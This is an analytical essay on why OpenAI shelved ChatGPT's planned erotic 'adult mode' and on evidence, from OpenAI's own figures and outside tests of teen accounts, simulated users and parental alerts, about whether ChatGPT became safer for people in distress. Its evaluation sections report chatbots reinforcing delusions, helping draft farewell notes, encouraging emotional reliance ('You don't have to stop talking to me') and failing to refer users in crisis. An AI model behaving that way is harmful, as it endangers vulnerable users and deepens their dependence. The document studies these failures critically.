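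OpenAI missed its December date for launching ChatGPT's adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on the plan, and all eight members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The members feared that erotic conversations would make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The objection had no formal force, and OpenAI told the members that it intended to go ahead anyway.

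The Journal's figures supported the worry about minors. At one point, OpenAI's age prediction system classed about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let through about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. OpenAI could presumably catch more minors by treating more doubtful users as under 18, but this would also lock out more adults.

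The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the system could misclassify about 10% of all users. That would include adults mistaken for minors, so the two error rates may not measure the same thing.

Better age checks would not have addressed the objection about dependence, which also applies to adults. OpenAI planned to allow only text at first, and a spokeswoman said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. Some employees still worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships.

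Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also raised concerns about the plan and lost her job soon afterwards, TechRadar reported, citing the Journal. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again, saying that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". The Decoder calls the delay indefinite, while Tangermann, writing about the same Journal report, says that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month. Both say the company still planned to release it. OpenAI told the Journal that it believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time.

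On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put its plan for an erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely, the news agency AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had even discussed scrapping the project entirely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

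The company does not appear to have revived the plan since. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

### Why OpenAI put the plan on hold

The council was probably not the main cause, because its members objected in January and OpenAI kept working towards a launch for about two more months.

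The best sign of the council's influence is that OpenAI told the Financial Times it would not decide until it had studied how erotic conversations and "emotional attachments" affect people over the long term. This is very close to the members' worry about dependence, but employees had raised the same worry, so the research plan does not show whose warning OpenAI listened to. Sriram's Reuters summary of the Financial Times report mentioned concerns among employees and investors but not the council. The Next Web included the advisers, though the "suicide coach" warning it repeated had already appeared in the Journal.

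Some investors also objected, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests that this objection may have decided the matter. That is the site's own inference, but it is plausible. Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, and if investors did not believe him, the plan had lost its main commercial argument.

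OpenAI had trained its models to avoid erotic content, and its engineers found this hard to reverse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were difficult to filter out. These problems and the age-prediction errors help explain the repeated delays. But they do not explain why OpenAI stopped in late March, because it was already dealing with both when it still planned to launch.

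A change in the company's priorities fits the timing best. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator. It wanted to concentrate on a "super app" built around ChatGPT and on business tools. Executives were cutting what they called peripheral projects, and adult mode was an obvious candidate. Priorities alone do not explain why OpenAI wanted research on emotional attachment before it returned to the idea, so concerns about harm probably had some influence too.

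OpenAI most likely gave up adult mode because it was narrowing its focus and the product was difficult and offered modest returns, with the council's opposition one reason among several. The members may also have had some influence through the press. The Journal published the "sexy suicide coach" remark shortly before the hold. In the week of the hold, OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business, so anyone worried about the company's reputation would have noticed the remark. It may have done more to stop adult mode than the council's private advice.

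OpenAI also asked for the council's view late. Altman had publicly promised the feature three months before the January briefing, so dropping it by then would have caused the company some embarrassment. The council objected unanimously, but OpenAI did not change course at that point. By June 2026, two of the eight members were no longer listed on OpenAI's web page, but no public evidence connects this with the dispute.

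One dispute cannot show how often OpenAI listens to the council. Newspapers report disputes, especially ones about sex, suicide and a famous chief executive, but they are much less likely to hear about it when a member stops a bad idea at an early meeting.

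## Whether ChatGPT became safer for vulnerable users

Most of the evidence that ChatGPT improved comes from OpenAI itself. On 27 October 2025, thirteen days after announcing the council, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many users show signs of serious distress each week, and said that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI released the update on 3 October and compared it with the 15 August version, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

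### OpenAI's measurements

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in substandard responses, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, hard cases rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on automated tests, August to October version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

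The small percentages in the first row represent many people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Of those users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, the figure Bentley (2026) gives for users who indicate a suicide plan or intent. The same calculation gives about 560,000 people a week who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

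These estimates are rough because rare events are hard to count. If 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false cases, more than the number of real ones. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially.

To judge the responses, OpenAI wrote detailed guides that describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 clinicians from the Global Physician Network helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would produce.

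The clinicians also saw less improvement than the automated tests did. On psychosis and mania, the automated score rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by about 89%. The clinicians found a 39% drop in failures, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that was more inclined to validate users. One set of conversations may have been harder than the other. But OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model, so the automated scores may partly show how well it had learned OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

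Even if bad responses did fall, harm may not have fallen as much. OpenAI counted every response that did not "fully comply" with its guides, which could include clumsy replies as well as dangerous ones. If the update mostly removed the clumsy ones, users would be little safer. Harm may also come from hundreds of individually acceptable replies that gradually replace time with friends. Researchers would have to follow users over time to measure that, rather than evaluate replies as OpenAI did.

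OpenAI reported the fall in bad responses in real conversations only as a proportion, without giving the starting rate. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The number of users has also grown, to more than a billion a week by September 2026, according to OpenAI. If the rate stayed 65% lower while use grew by a quarter, the total number of bad responses would be about 56% lower.

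Still, OpenAI improved its safety testing with the update. It added mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models, along with emotional reliance, which its launch tests had missed in April. It also built a set of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them.

OpenAI has since added more tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for an October model update, includes separate evaluations for users under 18, on MentalHealthBench, and in conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. Simulated users are valuable because they can react to the model's replies. In a fixed test, the user's next message stays the same however badly the model has just replied, so the conversation can't get steadily worse as a real one might.

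MentalHealthBench, the public test set that OpenAI released in September, also covers ordinary problems, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. It contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the answers, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short Chinese news item. The simulated people include teenagers, adults and caregivers.

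The breadth makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a single overall score less informative about danger. A model could do well on thousands of points about stress and relationships and still miss a veiled reference to suicide. How much that mistake would lower the score depends on how heavily the experts weighted it. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addressed a similar problem with HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test, by selecting 610 mental health conversations from its 5,000. Clinicians checked the selection, which was scored separately so that good answers about other illnesses would not hide poor ones about mental health.

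### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

Common Sense Media viewed ChatGPT much less favorably than OpenAI did. It rated the chatbot "High Risk" for young people on 23 October 2025, just before OpenAI published its figures. On 14 November, in an assessment with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" as a source of mental health support.

The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute combined the two test plans in 2026, when the launch of ChatGPT for Teens allowed a direct comparison. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both periods.

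The institute wrote 390 prompts for the mental health part, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered on accounts that gave the user's age as 13 and were linked to a parent.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
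| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one.

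A teenager may be better off telling a parent than calling a stranger, so the rise in the last row is good news. But advice to tell a trusted adult doesn't help a child whose parents are the problem, or who needs someone within minutes. Before the new version launched, nearly every response to the 201 prompts also contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe or had taken something, but afterwards only 13% did. Without such questions, teenagers are less likely to reveal how serious their situation is.

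The institute also found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests, and that it firmly refused sexual and romantic roleplay. Clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and better in some areas than before the launch. In one series of prompts about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum calorie intake or help hide the behaviour from a parent, and it repeatedly urged the child to see a paediatrician.

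ChatGPT did less well on emotional reliance. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much time the tester spent with it, ChatGPT acknowledged the worry but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had used the same words before the launch. It also agreed to talk all night, with a note about sleep. These exchanges seem to conflict with the rules OpenAI wrote for teenagers, although a few examples are weak evidence of how often such replies occur.

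In another case, a tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two responses the user preferred. OpenAI had learned in 2025 that user ratings can badly mislead it about a model, and someone who may be psychotic is an especially poor judge of which response is better.

Many teenagers may never get the protections. Testers spent seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as middle school homework and locker combinations. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but OpenAI's age prediction system never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

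The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked. The rating is based on how severe and how likely each harm is, not on an average of the results. A product fails on safety if it detects any of five severe dangers less than 95% of the time. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

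The institute acknowledges most of the study's limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the launch may not have caused the differences. The institute did not measure how closely its raters agreed, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also cautions against reading its 2025 and 2026 ratings as a trend, because both ChatGPT and the tests had changed.

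### Longer conversations

Many of the families suing OpenAI describe conversations that went on for weeks or months, which a single prompt can't reproduce. Transluce, a research organisation, came somewhat closer in August 2026 by having 157 simulated users hold more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with AI models. It tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, including OpenAI's. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

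Its results support the view that models have improved a lot. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and directed people to human help more often. GPT-4o and two older models from other companies, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model.

The remaining problems often arose when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves. In a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones, which closely resembles the 2025 case of the woman who wanted ChatGPT's help with her suicide note.

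Transluce tested the old models through developer interfaces because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, where the models may have behaved differently. For newer models, it compared the apps with the developer interfaces and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This is a little discouraging, because OpenAI had hoped to protect users partly through app features, such as sending sensitive conversations to a different model. But the finding covers several companies and may not apply equally to all of them.

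OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymized information about how people use their chatbots. That made the simulated users more realistic, but Transluce had to sign agreements with the companies it was examining. It also takes part in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments. Transluce published its transcripts and a template of the agreements, so others can check at least some of the work.

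A less favourable result came out in October from DistressBench, a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of the test conversations, the models recognized that the user was in distress but did not refer them to a resource such as a suicide hotline. They did worst in conversations with several turns, where they tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in Time, describes the same pattern, probably from the same study.

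The 35% figure combines results from three companies, so it is not ChatGPT's failure rate. It is also consistent with Transluce's finding that models refer people to human help more often than they used to, since the referral rate can rise a great deal and still leave a third of people without a referral.

### Alerts and human review

OpenAI added alerts to parents and trusted contacts because a user may still be in danger even when ChatGPT answers well. Outsiders know much less about how well these alerts work than about the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

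The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed public test of the parental alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and played four characters in crisis. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one included an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

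OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts, but it also means that a parent who links an account in the evening may get no alerts until late that night.

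The institute did receive four alerts in its broader tests. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. Each alert covered only a small part of what the testers had written. Before the launch, for example, 541 prompts on the account had warranted crisis resources. The later alerts also left out the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was current.

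Because the alerts came from accounts with weeks of troubling conversations, the institute concluded that OpenAI's system probably responds more to a history of distress than to one severe message. That would be a serious weakness, since a teenager's first disclosure may be the most urgent. But the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the dozen or so that produced none were free. With only four alerts, it is hard to say which difference mattered.

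Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from a missing alert whether the software overlooked the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided the danger was not acute. The first problem would call for better detection and the second for different rules or training. The institute says OpenAI has not published safety data for individual features that would settle this.

Staffing may also be a problem, as the Pulitzer Center's story about an overstretched OpenAI team suggests. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI needs far fewer for its alerts, which cover only teenagers with linked accounts and adults who have named a contact. For everyone else, it has to rely mainly on software and on what ChatGPT says.

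### Why the results differ

OpenAI reports large improvements, and the Youth AI Safety Institute reports an unacceptable product. Both can be right, because OpenAI mostly compared the new model with an old one, while the institute assessed whether the product was good enough for a child. GPT-5 went from 77% to 91% on a test of suicidal conversations, which cut its failures by about three-fifths but would still miss a 95% pass mark.

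OpenAI and the institute also looked for different things. A kind, sensible reply that urges a 13-year-old to tell her mother might satisfy OpenAI's guides but still count as a missed referral in the institute's test. Clinicians might well disagree about such a reply, as they did about roughly a quarter of the replies OpenAI showed them.

The results also depend on which conversations were tested. OpenAI's headline figure comes from real conversations, most of them presumably with adults, while its offline tests and those by Transluce use deliberately hard cases. The institute wrote its prompts for teenagers. Scale AI found that models did worse over several turns, though OpenAI reported strong results on its own long conversations. None of the tests reproduces a months-long relationship with a chatbot.

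ChatGPT probably gives far fewer dangerous answers to adults in obvious crisis now than it did in early 2025. The evidence is much weaker on emotional reliance, where the best numbers come from OpenAI itself, and on whether teenagers in danger reliably reach someone who can help. No study has measured whether fewer users come to harm.

These studies also don't isolate the council's effect. That would require comparing ChatGPT with a version OpenAI had developed without the council, and no such version exists. The timing doesn't help much either, because the October 2025 update came out before the council first met. Transluce found that older models from Anthropic and Google had problems like GPT-4o's and that newer models generally do better, which suggests broader causes. Better training methods, lawsuits and bad publicity could have led all these companies to make their models safer, regardless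 of the council's advice.
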